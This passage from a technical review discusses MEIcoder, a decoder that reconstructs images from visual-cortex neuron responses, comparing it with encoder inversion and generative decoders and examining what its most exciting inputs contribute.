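With 1,000 training pictures, MEIcoder had a higher two-way identification score, measured on features from an early AlexNet layer, than the second-best method trained on the full training set. With about 1,000 neurons, it scored above 95% by this measure on all three datasets, and with about 2,500, its reconstructions were good enough to tell handwritten digits apart.

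A score of 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a reconstruction with a 95% chance of beating each of 99 wrong pictures would beat all of them only 0.6% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The easier scores also level off early, whereas pixel correlation on Brainreader and the cat data was still rising when the researchers had used every available neuron, including all 46,875 simulated ones. They conclude that the number of neurons limits the reconstructions more than the number of pictures does.

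Encoder inversion also tolerates the loss of many neurons. *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* reconstructed ten-second film clips from about 8,000 mouse V1 neurons, with an average pixel correlation of 0.57. Setting the responses of half the neurons to zero lowered the correlation by 10%, and doing so for three quarters lowered it by 25%. MEIcoder's ability to work with few neurons may therefore be due as much to redundancy in the cortex as to the MEIs.

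### Filling the gaps with an image generator

Missing information can also come from a network that has learned what pictures look like. Cobos's team tried a small version of this on handwritten digits. They put a generator trained on digits in front of the encoding model and searched over the generator's 20 input numbers rather than over pixels. The reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals, and a digit classifier classified 99.3% of them correctly. But this generator can draw little except digits, so it would probably have produced a digit even if the mouse had seen a tree.

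Generators trained on photographs can mislead more subtly. Sobotka and colleagues show one MindEye2 reconstruction containing a woman's face and another containing a giraffe, neither of which was in the original picture. MindEye2's accuracy also varied much more from picture to picture than MEIcoder's.

Energy guided diffusion can also reconstruct pictures if the encoding model guides it towards an image whose predicted responses match the target responses. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested this with models of monkey V4, and 45 people judged its reconstructions closer to the original than those of plain encoder inversion 82% of the time. But on all three datasets in the MEIcoder comparison, its reconstructions had lower SSIM and pixel correlation than those of plain inversion. These results do not contradict each other, because the datasets and measures differ. People may prefer a sharp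 picture of roughly the right thing to a blurred one with accurately placed edges.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity*, used a pretrained video generator to reconstruct two-second film clips from the responses of 7,863 V1 neurons in one mouse. Their method, Ca2REAL, does not use MEIs. One part predicts a coarse grey film, which sets the layout. Another predicts CLIP features that describe the content, and the generator fills in the rest.

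Measured by another image network's features, its reconstructions were closer to the right clip than to a wrong one in 81.4% of comparisons, against 54.1% for the best of three simpler decoders. It had no consistent advantage in SSIM or pixel error. Huang's team did not compare it with encoder inversion or MEIcoder.

They also measured how much the generator relied on the neurons. During training, a loss term required the generator to have a lower error with the right responses than with responses to another clip. Without this term, the difference between the two errors fell from 0.175 to 0.0013, so the generator almost ignored the neurons. When the researchers blocked the content pathway in a test with simulated responses, cyclists vanished from two reconstructions, and an unrelated face-like pattern appeared in one of them. Huang and colleagues say such tests show that the output depends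 on the neurons, but cannot trace every object or texture to a response.

MEIs carry less of this risk because they describe what the neurons respond to rather than what the world contains. A wrong MEI can put an edge in the wrong place, but it cannot add a whole object that was not in the original image.

### What the MEIs contribute

Sobotka and colleagues removed or replaced parts of MEIcoder one at a time and averaged the results over the three datasets. Removing the MEIs, so that the context maps went straight to the compression step, lowered every score more than removing the embeddings or replacing the SSIM loss with squared error. They conclude that the MEIs are the main source of MEIcoder's performance.

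This test does not show which property of the MEIs matters. An MEI tells the decoder where in the picture a neuron looks and also which pattern it prefers. Without MEIs, the decoder loses both. If the one-layer network simply adds up its weighted inputs, the context map is

Cᵢ = rᵢa + (a part that depends only on the embedding)

where a is a single map that all the neurons share. Without an MEI, a change in any neuron's response would then alter its map in the same pattern, wherever its receptive field was. An activation function after the sum would let the embedding change that pattern, but only through 32 numbers per neuron. The core could not easily make up for this, because the filter sizes let each pixel of its output depend on a window only 21 pixels wide, in a picture 64 pixels wide.

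The decoder without MEIs is therefore a weak baseline. A stronger one would learn a location for each neuron, as the encoding models do.

Two further experiments on Brainreader suggest that a rough template provides much of the gain. The first replaced each MEI with the neuron's linear receptive field, estimated by regression. SSIM fell 9%, from 0.400 to 0.364, still well above the 0.321 of encoder inversion. In this comparison, the MEIs' nonlinear detail accounts for at most that 9%, and noise in the linear estimates may explain part of it.

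In the second, they added random noise to the MEIs, whose pixel values lie between −1 and 1:

| Standard deviation of the noise | SSIM |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.402 |
| 0.5 | 0.390 |
| 1 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 0.287 |

The MEIs have a standard deviation of 0.15 over the whole frame, so noise of 0.5 is more than three times as strong, yet it lowered the score by only 0.010. This is partly because an MEI concentrates its contrast in a small patch. The compression step also sums thousands of neural maps, so independent noise can partly cancel. Performance fell sharply only when the noise was much stronger than the pattern even inside the patch, and at the highest noise level MEIcoder performed worse than encoder inversion.

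Low-resolution MEIs were also enough. When the researchers doubled the width and height of the pictures but kept the original MEIs, SSIM was 0.340.

These results are consistent with MEIs mainly providing the decoder with each neuron's receptive field location and approximate preferred pattern. Two controls would separate the effects of location and pattern. Replacing each MEI with a smooth blob at the same place would leave only the location, and swapping MEIs between neurons with neighbouring receptive fields would keep the location but give each neuron the wrong pattern.

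### Is sparse firing the reason?

Sobotka and colleagues cite sparse firing as a reason to use MEIs, which they describe as a "head-start" for the decoder. They did not test whether MEIs help more for neurons that fire rarely. Their closest experiment grouped neurons by how poorly a linear model predicted them. MEIcoder reached an SSIM of 0.321 with the 3,000 most nonlinear neurons and 0.324 with the 3,000 least nonlinear. However, they did not train a version without MEIs on either group, and nonlinear neurons don't necessarily fire rarely.

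Yoshida and Ohki's results show that sparse firing does not prevent decoding if the decoder has good templates. They reconstructed pictures linearly, using 1,248 Gabor patterns as building blocks. About 20 strongly responding neurons were enough for the best reconstruction of a picture, and adding the rest of the population made it worse, probably because those neurons added more noise than information.

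Sparse firing even makes decoding easier in one respect: when few neurons are active and their templates overlap little, a weighted sum of the templates counts less of the picture twice. In the two-pixel example, the weighted sum failed because both neurons were active and their MEIs overlapped. Yoshida and Ohki found that the Gabor patterns of two neurons responding to the same picture typically overlapped by only about 4%.

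The difficulty thus lies in learning the templates, and an experiment by Yoshida and Ohki is relevant to MEIcoder here. They compared a decoder in which every neuron could contribute to every Gabor pattern with one in which each neuron contributed only to the patterns that an encoding model had linked to it. With 200 pictures, the restriction raised the goodness of fit from 0.08 to 0.10, where 1 would be perfect. In recordings with 1,000 to 2,000 pictures, both decoders scored 0.19. Only four recordings had the larger number of pictures, so this is weak evidence that knowledge from an encoding model mainly makes up for a shortage of data.

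MEIcoder ties with encoder inversion on the cat data, which fits the same pattern. That dataset has ten times as many training pictures as Brainreader and about 117 neurons per pixel, compared with about 4, so a decoder has less need of the information in most exciting inputs. But the cat neurons are also simulated and the pictures are much smaller, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

To test directly whether MEIs help because neurons fire rarely, one could rank the neurons by the share of training pictures that excite them, then train MEIcoder with and without MEIs on the rarest responders and, separately, on the most frequent. The two groups would need equal numbers of neurons and equally reliable responses, because neurons that seldom fire may also be noisier. If the explanation is right, MEIs should raise SSIM more for the rare responders. The gain should also shrink as the number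 of training pictures grows, since the decoder then has more responses from each neuron to learn from. Sobotka and colleagues trained MEIcoder on datasets of different sizes, but did not do this for the version without MEIs.
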